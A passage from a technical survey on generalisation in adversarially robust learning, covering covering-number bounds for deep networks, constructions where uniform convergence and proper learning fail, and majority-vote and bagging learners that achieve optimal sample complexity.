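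Many of the best bounds for ordinary learning use covers that compare functions only at the training inputs, and these covers do not carry over to the worst-case loss. If the only training input is 0, the functions f(z) = 0 and g(z) = 10|z| agree there, so either can represent the other in a cover at any scale. But if the adversary can move the input by up to 0.1, the maximum of f is 0 and the maximum of g is 1.

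Mustafa and colleagues (2022) fix this by placing a grid over the perturbation set and treating every shifted copy of a training input as an additional training input. Even a coarse grid with ten values per coordinate has 10^D points, and the bound depends on the logarithm of this number, which is proportional to D. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, calculate that for a network with k layers, this bound exceeds its non-adversarial counterpart by a factor of at least order √(kD).

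### Bounds for deep networks

Xiao, Fan and colleagues cover the weights instead of the outputs, because a small change in the weights changes the output only slightly at every bounded input. Consider a ReLU network with k layers and p weights in total. Let the inputs have Euclidean length at most B, let ε limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and let layer j have Frobenius norm at most M_j, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. For two classes and an L-Lipschitz loss, they prove that

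Rad_adv(H) ≤ 24L (B + ε) √( p ln(3k) ) M₁M₂⋯M_k / √n.

If every layer has width m, p is about km², so the bound grows with width and depth as m√(k ln k), apart from the product of the norms. In one constructed case, the complexity of the worst-case margins is at least of order (B + ε)M₁M₂⋯M_k/√n. A general bound on the complexity of the margins therefore can't avoid the product of the norms, though it might be possible to remove the factor √p.

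In practice, the product of the layer norms makes the bounds too large to be useful. Nineteen layers with a norm of 3 each give a product of about 1.2 billion, and Xiao and colleagues report that their bounds exceed 10⁹ for VGG networks, a family of convolutional image classifiers, on CIFAR-10.

Much of this excess is avoidable when the loss cannot exceed 1. The same cover of the weights has at most (3k(B + ε)M₁M₂⋯M_k/r)^p elements for a 1-Lipschitz loss. If we put this number directly into the finite-cover bound above, the product of norms appears only inside a logarithm:

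2r + √( ( p ln( 3k(B + ε)M₁M₂⋯M_k / r ) + ln(2/δ) ) / 2n ).

For a network with 19 layers and 20 million weights, 50,000 training images, a norm product of 10⁹, B + ε = 57 and r = 0.01, the bound is about 82. This is far below a billion but still useless for a loss of at most 1. It remains large because of the number of weights.

The latest work on uniform-norm covers suggests how much room is left. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, study fully connected, convolutional and residual networks whose weights and biases all lie in a fixed range. Different parameters can define the same function. For example, doubling all the weights and the bias going into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights going out changes nothing, and neither does reordering the neurons within a layer. If p counts all weights and biases,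 s the neurons or channels that can be rescaled in this way and G the possible reorderings, then

N(r) ≤ (C/G) r^−(p − s),

where C depends on the architecture but not on r. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent for hidden layers of width at least two, so no better uniform-norm cover can reduce the exponent below p − s. They point out that the uniform norm makes their bounds suitable for adversarial training, and the inequality for suprema is the reason.

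These symmetries reduce ln N(r) only slightly. A network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output has 78,601 parameters. Rescaling removes 100 of them from the exponent, and reordering lowers ln N(r) by 364. At r = 0.01, ln N(r) would still be about 361,000 if C were 1. With 60,000 training examples, the bound on the gap would then be 1.75, and reducing its square-root term to 0.1 would require about 18 million examples.

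*Bridging the Gap* aims to remove the dependence on the parameter count. Its main theorem states that deep networks have an adversarial bound of the same form as a well-known ordinary bound by Bartlett and colleagues, which depends only logarithmically on width and input dimension when the norms are fixed. The only change would be to replace the largest length of a clean input with that of a perturbed one.

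However, the published proof has a gap, although the theorem may still be true. The proof uses a cover, a set of representative weight matrices such that, for any inputs and any matrix W, some representative gives nearly the same outputs as W on those inputs. The representative may depend on the inputs. But in the adversarial comparison, the perturbed inputs also depend on the representative, and the proof assumes that the chosen one is still close to W on them, which the definition of a cover does not guarantee. It would be enough for each W to have a single representative that works for all perturbed inputs, but covers with that stronger property are the larger ones that Xiao, Fan and colleagues use.

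| Bound | Loss and network | Growth with width m and depth k for fixed norms |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Semidefinite surrogate, one hidden layer | Logarithmic in m |
| Awasthi and colleagues | Worst-case loss, one hidden layer | √(Dm) |
| Xiao, Fan and colleagues | Worst-case loss, any depth | m√(k ln k) |
| Mustafa and colleagues | Worst-case loss, any depth | At least √(kD) times the ordinary bound |
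| *Bridging the Gap* | Worst-case loss, any depth, incomplete proof | As in the ordinary bound |

Even a bound that is far too large might rank networks correctly. Xiao, Fan and colleagues trained 88 VGG models and found that the product of the weight norms, divided by the margin on the training data, was consistently larger after adversarial training than after standard training. One adversarially trained VGG-19 network had an adversarial error of 0.02% on the CIFAR-10 training images and 58.9% on the test images. On clean images, the gap between its training and test error was 26 percentage points, compared with 10 for a network with standard training.

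These results fit the idea that large weights harm robust generalisation, but they do not establish it, because the two training methods differ in more than weight size. Stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights directly, reduced both the norms and the gap. It also made the training data harder to fit, and training failed altogether at a setting of 0.01.

### Zero-one losses

The covering argument gives no useful bound for the zero-one loss itself. Two different classifiers disagree on at least one input, where one has a loss of 0 and the other a loss of 1, so their distance in the uniform norm is 1 however similar they are. A cover at any scale below 1 must therefore contain every classifier in H. For thresholds on a line, the cover is infinite even though the VC dimension is 1.

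Networks avoid this problem because they compute a score before they choose a label. The ramp loss of that score is never below the zero-one loss, so a bound on the worst-case ramp loss also bounds the adversarial error rate. However, the average training loss then counts every example that the adversary can push below a margin of γ, even if its label stays correct, and the cover of the scores must be finer by a factor of 1/γ.

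Classifiers that output only labels have no margin, so uniform convergence for such a class depends on d_L, the VC dimension of its worst-case losses.

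## Where uniform convergence fails for robust learning

An adversary can raise the VC dimension of the losses from 1 to any number. Montasser and colleagues prove this with classifiers that agree on every clean example and differ only in where an adversary can fool them. They use the same idea to prove a stronger result, that there is a class of VC dimension 1 that no learner can learn robustly if it has to output a member of the class.

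### Two points and four classifiers

Suppose inputs are numbers and the adversary can move an input by up to ε = 1. Take two examples, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 10, both labelled +, whose perturbation sets don't overlap. Each of four classifiers outputs + everywhere except at its own weak points, where it outputs −.

| Classifier | Weak point near x₁ = 0 | Weak point near x₂ = 10 | Worst-case losses at x₁ and x₂ |
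|---|---|---|---|
| h₀₀ | none | none | 0, 0 |
| h₁₀ | 0.3 | none | 1, 0 |
| h₀₁ | none | 10.3 | 0, 1 |
| h₁₁ | 0.6 | 10.6 | 1, 1 |

The last column contains all four patterns of zeros and ones, so the worst-case losses have VC dimension 2.

The classifiers themselves have VC dimension 1. The input 0.3 can get either label, so the dimension is at least 1. To label two inputs in all four ways, a class needs at least two classifiers that output − on the first input, one for each label of the second. At most one classifier in this class outputs − on any given input, so the dimension is less than 2.

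The construction extends to m examples with separate perturbation sets. Montasser and colleagues define one classifier for each string of m zeros and ones. If a string has a 1 in position i, its classifier has a weak point in U(xᵢ) that no other classifier uses. With ten examples, there are 1,024 classifiers and 512 weak points in each perturbation set, which easily fit in a ball. The VC dimension d is still 1, for the same reason as before. The worst-case losses produce all 2^m patterns on the m examples, so d_L = m.

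Suppose P gives equal probability to m = 2,000 such examples, and the learner draws 1,000 of them. Some classifier in the class has a weak point near every example outside the training set and none near any example in it. Its empirical adversarial risk is zero, but its adversarial risk is at least one half. Without the adversary, every classifier in the class classifies all 2,000 examples correctly, so every ordinary generalisation gap is zero.

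### What the perturbed distributions have in common

These classifiers have almost nothing in common once the adversary has moved the data. If T_h moves only the examples on which it can fool h, then P_h places their probability on the weak points of h. Every other classifier g is right at those points, so

R_{P_h}(g) = 0 for every g other than h.

Data perturbed against one classifier therefore carry no information about the adversarial risk of another. A learner can attack its current classifier, add the successful attacks to its training set and pick a new classifier that fits everything so far, but each round rules out only one of the 2^m classifiers, the one it has just attacked.

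Even if the learner computes every worst-case loss on the clean sample, a classifier's robustness there is no evidence that it will be robust on unseen examples. For any pattern of losses on the unseen examples, some classifier has that pattern and zero loss on the sample.

Learning is still possible here because the class contains a classifier with no weak points, which the learner can always choose. Robust ERM might choose a different one, since many other classifiers also have zero empirical adversarial risk. Montasser and colleagues remove the classifier with no weak points so that every method of choosing from the class fails.

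### Proper learners

A proper learner always outputs a member of H, whatever loss or penalty it minimises. Robust ERM is one example. An improper learner may output any function from inputs to labels, such as a majority vote over several members of H.

A class H is properly robustly learnable if, for every α and δ, some proper learner comes within α of the lowest adversarial risk in H with probability at least 1 − δ, using a sample size that works for all distributions. In ordinary learning, requiring the learner to be proper doesn't change which classes are learnable, because ERM learns every class of finite VC dimension.

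For each sample size n, Montasser and colleagues construct a class H of VC dimension at most 1 on which every proper learner can fail at robust learning. For any such learner, there is a distribution on which some member of H has zero adversarial risk, but the learner's output from n samples has adversarial risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

The class consists of the classifiers from the construction with 3n examples that have exactly n weak points. P is uniform over 2n of these examples, and the learner does not know which. The classifier whose weak points all lie near the other n examples is perfectly robust on P.

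With n = 1, there are three examples and three classifiers, each with one weak point. P is uniform over two of the examples, and the learner sees one of them. It should choose a classifier whose weak point is near an unseen example, but one of the two unseen examples belongs to P, and the learner cannot tell which from the sample. It guesses wrong half the time and then has an adversarial risk of 1/2, so its expected adversarial risk is 1/4.

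The general proof is the same guess repeated n times. Choose P at random, and suppose the learner has seen k different examples, where k is at most n. Of the 3n − k unseen examples, 2n − k belong to P, so each belongs to P with probability

(2n − k) / (3n − k) ≥ 1/2.

The learner's classifier has n weak points. Each one increases the classifier's risk with probability at least one half if it is near an unseen example, and always if it is near a seen one. On average, the adversary can therefore fool the classifier on at least n/2 of the 2n examples in P, so the expected risk is at least 1/4. This average is over the possible choices of P, so at least one P has an expected risk of at least 1/4.

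A risk between 0 and 1 with a mean of at least 1/4 exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. If the probability were lower, the mean would be below 1/7 + (6/7)(1/8) = 1/4.

These constants are conservative. With n = 100, a sample typically contains about 79 different examples, and even the best proper learner has an average adversarial risk of about 27%. The published proof also has a small error. It counts only losses on unseen examples, so it doesn't cover learners whose weak points lie near examples they have already seen. The result still holds because those learners do worse.

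The function that labels every point + has zero adversarial risk on all these distributions. It is not in H, so only an improper learner can return it.

### One class for every sample size

Each of these classes is finite, so by the finite-class bound, robust ERM succeeds with a large enough sample. Montasser and colleagues combine them into a class for which no sample size is enough. They place infinitely many groups of examples in the input space, with all perturbation sets disjoint. Group n contains 3n examples and has its own class H_n, built as above. Every member of H_n also predicts − on the examples of all other groups. The combined class H is the union of all the H_n.

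H still has VC dimension at most 1, because no pair of inputs can get all four labelings. If the pair includes a weak point, only one classifier outputs − at that point, so the pair cannot get both labelings that require a − there. Two examples from the same group always get the same label, and two from different groups never both get +. All other inputs always get +.

For a sample of size n, let P be the hard distribution on group n. All its examples are positive, so a classifier from any other group is wrong on all of them, even without an adversary. No choice outside H_n is therefore better for the learner than one inside it, where the guessing argument applies. So no sample size guarantees that a proper learner achieves an adversarial risk of at most 1/8 with probability above 6/7.

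Montasser and colleagues write that proper learners fail "even with an unbounded number of samples", which is true only if the distribution may depend on the sample size. Robust ERM succeeds on any one of these distributions once it has seen all 2n examples, but no single sample size is enough for all of them.

### Halfspaces

The construction works because each classifier's weak points are unrelated to those of the others. The weak points of halfspaces can't vary this freely, because against a given halfspace the adversary moves every positive example in one direction and every negative example in the opposite direction. *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* proves that d_L = D + 1 for halfspaces in D dimensions, the same as their ordinary VC dimension. This holds for every ε and for perturbations bounded in any norm.

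To see why, write a halfspace as the sign of ⟨w, x⟩ − b, with w scaled to have dual norm 1. It classifies (x, y) correctly under every permitted perturbation exactly when its margin y(⟨w, x⟩ − b) is greater than ε. Take any D + 2 examples and let mᵢ be the margin on example i. The margins are linear functions of only D + 1 numbers, the coordinates of w and b, so there are coefficients cᵢ, not all zero, such that Σ cᵢmᵢ = 0 for every halfspace. We can assume Σ cᵢ ≥ 0, flipping all the signs if necessary.

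Suppose some halfspace were robust on exactly the examples with cᵢ > 0. Then no term cᵢ(mᵢ − ε) would be negative and at least one would be positive, so their sum would be positive. But

Σ cᵢ(mᵢ − ε) = −ε Σ cᵢ ≤ 0.

So no halfspace produces this pattern of losses, and d_L is at most D + 1. It is also at least D + 1, because halfspaces can label some set of D + 1 points in every way, and spreading them out makes all the margins exceed ε.

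If the adversary may also change one coordinate without limit, then on every example it can fool every halfspace that uses this coordinate, and d_L falls to D.

Uniform convergence over halfspaces thus needs on the order of D/α² examples with or without an adversary. This is a worst case over all distributions, and on a particular distribution robust learning can still need many more examples than ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues cite a result by Schmidt and colleagues on data from two spherical Gaussian distributions in D dimensions. The number of examples that ordinary learning needs on these data does not grow with D, but robust learning needs at least on the order of √D/log D. Both numbers are within the general bound for halfspaces, and the gap arises because ordinary learning is unusually easy on these data.

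### Perturbation sets with finitely many points

Uniform convergence also holds if every U(x) has at most k points. In this case, d_L is at most of order d log k. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022) study this setting in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, and Montasser's thesis credits them with the bound and gives a short proof.

Take m examples. Together they have at most mk perturbed versions, and the labels that h gives to these versions determine all m of its worst-case losses. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, H can label mk points in at most (emk/d)^d ways. If the losses realise all 2^m patterns, then

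2^m ≤ (emk/d)^d,

which fails once m is much larger than d log k.

In 2019, the best bound for robust ERM grew slightly faster than k, and Montasser and colleagues did not know whether a proper learner could do much better. This lemma shows that robust ERM can. Montasser and colleagues' construction shows that the factor log k is sometimes necessary for proper learners. With d = 1 and m examples, it uses perturbation sets of k = 2^(m−1) + 1 points, so d_L is about log₂ k + 1.

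Perturbation sets for digital images are finite. With 8-bit colour and ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 possible levels, so the largest perturbation sets contain k = 17^3072 images, and log₂ k is about 12,557. For a class with d = 1, the counting argument then limits d_L to about 12,570. Uniform convergence must therefore hold on such images once the sample is large enough, but it may need thousands of times more data than d alone suggests. The perturbation sets are also large enough to construct the hard class for n = 4,500, so for some class of VC dimension at most 1 on 8-bit images, 4,500 examples are too few for any proper learner.

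### Are the classes too artificial to matter?

The classifiers in this class answer + everywhere except at a few hand-picked inputs. Nobody would choose such a class, so it is reasonable to suspect that the result depends on this construction and doesn't apply to classes that people use.

The argument still holds if we replace each isolated weak point with a tiny ball, as long as the balls do not overlap, because each input still has at most one classifier that answers −.

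A large gap between d and d_L also appears in a much simpler class. The earlier construction in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* uses all classifiers that label a single point of the D-dimensional integer grid + and every other point −. No classifier labels two points +, so d = 1. The adversary may change each coordinate by up to 1.

In two dimensions, take the examples (−1, 1) and (1, −1), both labelled −. The classifier with its + at (0, 1) is vulnerable only on the first example, because (0, 1) is within reach of (−1, 1) but not of (1, −1). The classifier with its + at (1, 0) is vulnerable only on the second example, the one with its + at (0, 0) is vulnerable on both, and the one with its + at (1, 1) is vulnerable on neither. The same construction with D examples in D dimensions shows that d_L is at least D.

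This class is learnable, but it needs more data than its VC dimension suggests. Each classifier is vulnerable on exactly the negative examples in a box around its + point, and axis-aligned boxes in D dimensions have VC dimension 2D. Positive examples don't raise d_L, because every classifier in the class is vulnerable on all of them. So d_L lies between D and 2D, and robust ERM succeeds with a sample proportional to D. Total failure requires specially arranged weak points, as in the construction of Montasser and colleagues.

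For neural networks, a failure of uniform convergence doesn't imply that proper learning fails. A large enough network can output − on any finite collection of small regions and + elsewhere, so a class of such networks can contain all 2^m classifiers of the construction. Its d_L is then at least m, since adding hypotheses never lowers d_L. But the class also contains the network that outputs + everywhere, and a proper learner may return it. The impossibility result for proper learners therefore doesn't apply to the larger class. Montasser and colleagues leave open whether any class of networks of practical interest has such a gap between proper and improper learning.

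### Evidence from neural networks

One chapter of Robey's *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024) studies how to train a network to have low adversarial loss while keeping its clean loss below a set limit. Its guarantees assume that, with high probability, every network in the class has an adversarial generalisation gap below a bound that falls as the sample grows. Robey acknowledges that classical theory does not imply this, but sees "a growing body of evidence" that it holds in practice for deep networks. The paper behind the chapter, *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (2021), makes the same assumption.

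As evidence, Robey cites theoretical bounds on sample complexity rather than measurements of trained networks. For networks with bounded weights and a continuous loss, the covering bounds of the previous section prove robust uniform convergence given enough data, so these networks cannot fail at every sample size as the combined class does. But those covering bounds are far too loose to show that the gap is small in practice.

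In a 2026 paper on bagging, Montasser takes the large adversarial generalisation gaps seen in experiments as a sign that adversarial training and uniform convergence alone may not be enough for provable robust learning.

At the sample sizes people use, the measurements support Montasser. Uniform convergence requires a small gap for every network in the class, so a single network with a large gap is a counterexample. The VGG-19 network in the previous section withstood attacks on almost all of its 50,000 training images but on fewer than half of the test images. Robust overfitting is too common for an unlucky sample to explain such gaps. Robey's assumption could still hold with a bound that falls very slowly as the sample grows, but at 50,000 images the bound would have to be so large that it guarantees little.

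The overfitting is much weaker evidence that networks behave like the classifiers in the construction. Those classifiers have no generalisation gap on clean data, while the VGG-19 network had a large gap there too. The ordinary VC bound for a network of that size allows large gaps even without an adversary. A badly overfitted network also doesn't show that proper learning is impossible, because other weights for the same architecture might have low adversarial risk, and a different training method might find them from the same images.

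## Learning robustly without uniform convergence

A learner that may output functions outside H can robustly learn every class of finite VC dimension d, whatever the perturbation sets. Montasser and colleagues proved this in 2019, in the same paper that shows how proper learners fail. Their learner can need a number of examples exponential in d. In 2026, two papers replaced it with simple majority votes that need no more examples than ordinary learning, up to constant factors.

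### Boosting and sample compression

The 2019 learner also outputs a majority vote over members of H. It first runs robust ERM on every group of n₀ training examples, where n₀ is proportional to d. If some member of H is perfectly robust on the sample, each of these classifiers correctly labels every perturbation of the n₀ examples it trained on. The learner then collects all perturbations of all training examples, with their labels. There may be infinitely many perturbations, but the list of classifiers is finite, so the learner can keep one representative for each pattern of correct and incorrect predictions across the classifiers.

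Boosting builds the vote from this list. Each round reweights the perturbed points and adds a classifier that does well under the new weights. Such a classifier always exists. By ordinary VC theory, for any weighting there are n₀ points such that every member of H that classifies them all correctly errs on less than a third of the total weight. Each of these points is a perturbation of a training example, so robust ERM on those training examples classifies all n₀ points correctly. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the votes are correct at every perturbation of every training example.

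Fitting the sample perfectly is weak evidence of low adversarial risk by itself, but here a small part of the sample determines the whole vote. If k of the n examples determine a classifier, the other n − k act as a test set for it. There are at most n^k ordered choices of the k examples, so the argument for finite classes applies, and the adversarial risk is at most of order (k ln n + ln(1/δ))/n. This sample compression bound does not depend on d_L, because its proof does not count patterns of worst-case losses.

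The size of k depends on how many voters the learner keeps. A random sample of the voters is enough if, at every input, the fraction of them that vote correctly is close to the fraction among all the voters. This takes on the order of d* voters, where d* is the dual VC dimension of H, which swaps the roles of inputs and hypotheses. It is the size of the largest set of hypotheses for which every pattern of labels occurs at some input. Thresholds have d* = 1 because no two of them produce all four patterns. For example, cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.6 produce (−, −), (+, −) and (+, +) but never (−, +). For halfspaces, d* is at most proportional to D. In general it can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, which is 2,047 for d = 10.

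Each voter depends on about d examples, so k is of order d·d*. In the realisable case, the learner therefore needs on the order of d·d*/α examples, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 10, this can be about 2,000 times as many as ordinary learning requires.

### The global one-inclusion graph

*Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2022) gives a learner that is close to optimal for every class and every perturbation set, but does not establish how the learner's sample size depends on d. The learner generalises the one-inclusion graph, a tool from ordinary learning theory.

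The learner is given n inputs and all but one of their labels. Each vertex of the ordinary graph is a labeling of the n inputs that some member of H produces, and an edge joins two labelings that differ at a single input. If the known labels are consistent with both values of the missing label, an edge joins the two possible labelings. The learner chooses a direction for every edge in advance and predicts the missing label using the labeling the edge points to. The edges can be directed so that at most d point away from each vertex. The learner errs only when an edge points away from the true labeling, so it makes at most d mistakes when each of the n labels is hidden once.

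This fails with an adversary because the test input is a perturbation z, which is no longer an independent draw from the distribution of the training inputs. Each z also has its own graph, so the learner may label two perturbations of the same x differently.

The global graph covers all inputs. Its vertices are all the collections of n labelled examples on which some member of H is perfectly robust. An edge joins two collections that share n − 1 examples if the two remaining examples have opposite labels and a perturbation z in common. The direction of the edge decides how the learner labels z after seeing the n − 1 shared examples. If every vertex has at most k examples with at least one edge pointing away from the vertex, the learner's expected adversarial risk is at most k/n. When the directions are chosen to minimise the largest number of such examples at any vertex, the learner's worst-case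 expected risk from 2n − 1 examples is at most four times the lowest that any learner can guarantee from n.

The graph also yields a dimension that is finite exactly when H is robustly learnable. It is the largest n for which some finite part of the graph has a vertex with a count of at least n/3 no matter how we direct the edges. This dimension can be finite even when d is infinite, for example when the adversary can replace any input with any other, since a single example then shows which constant classifier to choose. But the graph can be infinite, which makes both the learner and the dimension hard to compute. Montasser and colleagues conjectured that the dimension is at most a constant times d.

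They also showed a limit on learners that use U only at the training examples, as adversarial training and the 2019 learner do. Their construction has many pairs of a positive and a negative example, each with a point z that the adversary can reach from exactly one of the two, and H labels these points in every possible way. A learner that knows U everywhere can label every z correctly without any data, but one that sees U only at the training examples has to guess for the pairs it has not seen, and for every sample size some U gives it an expected risk of at least 1/6. This class has infinite VC dimension. When d is finite, the learners below achieve the ordinary rate knowing U only at the training examples.

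### Voting over parts of the sample

Montasser proved the conjecture in August 2026 with a much simpler learner, and Hanneke and Shaeiri independently reached the same sample size in September. Both use bagging, which here means training many classifiers by robust ERM on random parts of the sample and taking a majority vote. Montasser draws the parts with replacement from the first t examples, with t chosen at random between n/4 and n − 1. Hanneke and Shaeiri keep each example with probability one half, which amounts to a vote over all 2^n subsets. They call this binomial bagging.

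The hard class from the previous section, in which no two classifiers share a weak point, shows why a vote can succeed where each of its members fails. We can measure how well the vote does on new data by leaving out one training example at a time and testing the vote trained on the rest. Because the examples are independent draws from P, the one left out is as good as a fresh test example.

Suppose the adversary can fool the vote at a perturbation z of the example left out. Then at least half of the subsets without that example produce a classifier that is wrong at z. Only one classifier in the class is wrong at z, so at least a quarter of all subsets of the full sample produce it. At most four classifiers can be that common. A subset can produce one of them only if it omits every example on which that classifier is vulnerable. If a common classifier causes r mistakes, at most one subset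 in 2^r can produce it, so r is at most 2. The vote therefore makes at most eight leave-one-out mistakes, however large the sample.

For the class built for n = 100, this gives an expected adversarial risk of at most 8/101, or about 8%. Even the best proper learner averages about 27% on the same problem.

### The counting proof

Hanneke and Shaeiri extend this argument to every class of VC dimension d. In a general class, many classifiers can be wrong at z, but the Sauer–Shelah lemma limits how many error patterns they produce.

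We take n examples on which some member of H is perfectly robust. For each subset A of these examples, let h_A be the classifier that robust ERM returns on A. Example i is a mistake if the vote of the classifiers h_A, over all subsets A that exclude i, is wrong at some point in U(xᵢ). For each mistake, we fix one such point as the witness zᵢ. The proof shows that the number of mistakes, q, is at most 60d. In the numerical case, d = 10 and n = 60,000, and we suppose for contradiction that q = 600.

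1. For each mistake i, at least half of the subsets without i produce a classifier that is wrong at zᵢ. These make up at least a quarter of all 2^n subsets. Averaged over all subsets, h_A is therefore wrong at q/4 or more of the witnesses, which is 150 in the numerical case.

2. At least one subset in 16 produces a classifier that is wrong at q/5 or more of the witnesses, here 120. To see this, let g be the fraction of such subsets. The average number of errors is at most gq + (1 − g)q/5, and this is at least q/4 only if g ≥ 1/16.

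3. A classifier's error pattern records at which of the q witnesses it is wrong. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, the members of H produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns when q ≥ d, here about 1.3 × 10²². Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least a fraction 1/(16(eq/d)^d) of all subsets, or one in 2.1 × 10²³.

4. If h_A is wrong at zᵢ, then A does not contain example i, because robust ERM is right at every perturbation of the examples it trained on. All the subsets that produce this pattern therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples. At most one subset in 2^(q/5) does so, which is one in 1.3 × 10³⁶.

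5. Steps 3 and 4 can both hold only if 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/d)^d. At q = 60d, the left side is 4,096^d and the right side is about 16 × 163^d, so the inequality fails. It also fails for every larger q, because the left side grows faster.

The vote therefore makes at most 600 mistakes on 60,000 examples. The constant 60 is larger than necessary, since for d = 10 the inequality already fails at q = 349. The example left out is equivalent to a fresh one, so a vote trained on 59,999 examples has an expected adversarial risk of at most 1%. This holds for every perturbation set and every distribution on which some member of H is perfectly robust, even if d_L is infinite.

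The bound of 60d/n also does not depend on the size of the perturbation sets, whereas the uniform convergence bound contained a factor of log₂ k, about 12,557 for 8-bit CIFAR-10 images. But a bound of 60d/n is informative only when n exceeds 60d, which means more than 60 million training examples for a network with a VC dimension of one million.

Both papers combine votes trained on the first t examples, for many values of t, to obtain a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The resulting risk is of order (d + ln(1/δ))/n, so reaching an error of α requires on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/α examples.

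### One witness for the whole vote

The dependence of the perturbed distribution on h would normally break the proof at step 3. If we evaluated each h_A at its own worst point in every U(xᵢ), there could be as many as 2^q error patterns, whatever d is. We instead evaluate all 2^n classifiers at the same q witnesses, which are points where the votes fail. The ordinary VC dimension of H bounds the number of error patterns on any fixed list of points. The witnesses depend on the sample, but the bound holds for each sample separately and does not require independence between examples.

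Montasser's proof expresses the same idea with a transport map. Let φ be a map, chosen independently of the sample, that sends each input x to some point of U(x). The moved examples (φ(x), y) are independent draws from a single perturbed distribution. Robust ERM is correct at every perturbation of the training examples, so it makes no mistakes on the moved ones. On this distribution it is an ordinary learner with zero training error, so its expected error there is at most of order (d/n) ln(n/d).

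This holds for every φ, so we may choose the worst one. Let φ(x) be a point of U(x) at which robust ERM is most often wrong across random training samples S. The point depends on P and on the learning rule, but not on the sample the learner happens to draw. With h_S for the output of robust ERM on S, it follows that

E over (x, y) of sup over z in U(x) of Pr_S( h_S(z) ≠ y )

is at most of order d/n, up to a logarithm that Montasser removes with a sharper bound. The expected adversarial risk of a single robust ERM is

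E over (x, y) of E_S of sup over z in U(x) of 1[ h_S(z) ≠ y ],

which need not fall with n. For every n, the hard class has a distribution on which it is at least 1/4.

The two expressions differ only in whether the adversary chooses z before or after learning which classifier it faces. The earlier example with h₁ and h₂ showed a similar gap.

An adversary attacking the vote knows the vote, but it succeeds at z only if at least half of the voters are wrong there. The adversarial risk of a vote over many fresh samples is therefore at most twice the first expression. A real learner has only one sample, so Montasser applies the bound with the sample in place of P and random draws from it in place of fresh samples. Each example is missing from such a draw with probability at least 1/e, so it is left out often enough for the leave-one-out test.

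### When no hypothesis is perfectly robust

If every member of H has some adversarial risk, robust ERM can be wrong on examples it trained on, and step 4 fails. In this case, Hanneke and Shaeiri compare the errors of h_A on omitted and retained examples. Example i gets the sign +1 if the random subset A omits it and −1 if A retains it. The number of errors on omitted witnesses minus the number on retained witnesses is the sum of h_A's error indicators, each multiplied by its random sign. Because the witnesses are fixed, a Rademacher complexity bound shows that the expected difference is at most of order √(dn).

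The leave-one-out loss on an example is the share of voters that are wrong at the witness. The retained examples add little excess loss because robust ERM makes no more adversarial errors on them than any other member of H. The total loss therefore exceeds the lowest number of adversarial errors in H by at most order √(dn).

A plain majority is too crude here, because it discards how close each vote was. Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner keeps the share of votes for + as a score, averages the scores over different values of t, and uses about a third of the sample to choose the cut-off. If R* is the lowest adversarial risk in H, then with probability at least 1 − δ the output ĥ satisfies

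R_adv(ĥ) ≤ R* + C ( √( R* (d + ln(1/δ)) / n ) + (d + ln(1/δ)) / n ),

where C is a universal constant. When R* = 0, this is the bound of order d/n again. Otherwise, of order (d + ln(1/δ))/α² examples are always enough. No learner can improve on either rate for all perturbation sets, because U(x) may contain only x, and robust learning is then ordinary learning. Montasser handles this case with the reduction from the 2019 paper, which costs an extra factor of about ln² n.

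### The number of robust ERM calls

Computing the exact binomial vote is infeasible because, with n = 60,000, the number of subsets has more than 18,000 digits. As in the 2019 learner, on the order of d* randomly selected voters approximate the full vote at every input simultaneously. The table lists the resources required, up to constants and omitting terms in ln(1/δ).

| Learner | Examples if R* = 0 | Examples otherwise | Robust ERM calls if R* = 0 |
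|---|---|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues, 2019 | d·d*/α, times logarithms | d·d*/α², times logarithms | n^d |
| Montasser, 2026 | d/α | d/α², times logarithms | d* |
| Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026 | d/α | d/α² | n(d* + ln n) |

The calls in both 2026 learners can run in parallel, whereas each round of boosting has to wait for the one before.

The exponential growth has therefore moved from the data required to the computation required, and Montasser proves that it is unavoidable for some classes. For every d, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes fewer than d* calls can have adversarial risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has. For d = 10, 2,046 calls are too few. In ordinary learning, a vote over three ERM classifiers is enough for the optimal rate.

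The construction gives the learner too little information about H. However the learner chooses its calls, some pair of points receives the same label from every hypothesis it has seen, while the perfectly robust hypothesis labels the two points differently. A random permutation of the inputs hides which point is which. The learner is then wrong almost half the time on new examples, however it combines the hypotheses. The result applies only to learners that access H only through robust ERM. It also concerns specially built classes, and on the order of D calls are enough for halfspaces.

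The proofs for R* = 0 also require each voter to correctly classify every perturbation of its training examples, which adversarial training does not guarantee. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether bagging adversarially trained networks would improve robust generalisation.

For some classes, a proper learner is enough. Hanneke and Shaeiri use the projection number of H, which is the smallest k ≥ 2 such that, for every finite collection of hypotheses, some member of H matches the majority vote wherever fewer than a fraction 1/k of the collection differs from that vote. Thresholds that all point the same way have k = 2, because their majority vote is itself a threshold with its cut-off at the median. When k is finite and R* = 0, a proper learner needs on the order of (k d ln k + ln(1/δ))/α examples, with or without an adversary. The class in the previous section on which every proper learner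 fails must therefore have an infinite projection number.

### Comparing against a larger perturbation set

Tolerant learning, which *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022) introduced, makes the learner's task easier by changing the comparison. The adversary can move inputs by up to ε, but the learner only has to match the best hypothesis against a stronger adversary that can move them by up to (1 + γ)ε. With the radius as a superscript, the goal is

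R_adv^ε(ĥ) ≤ min over h in H of R_adv^((1+γ)ε)(h) + α.

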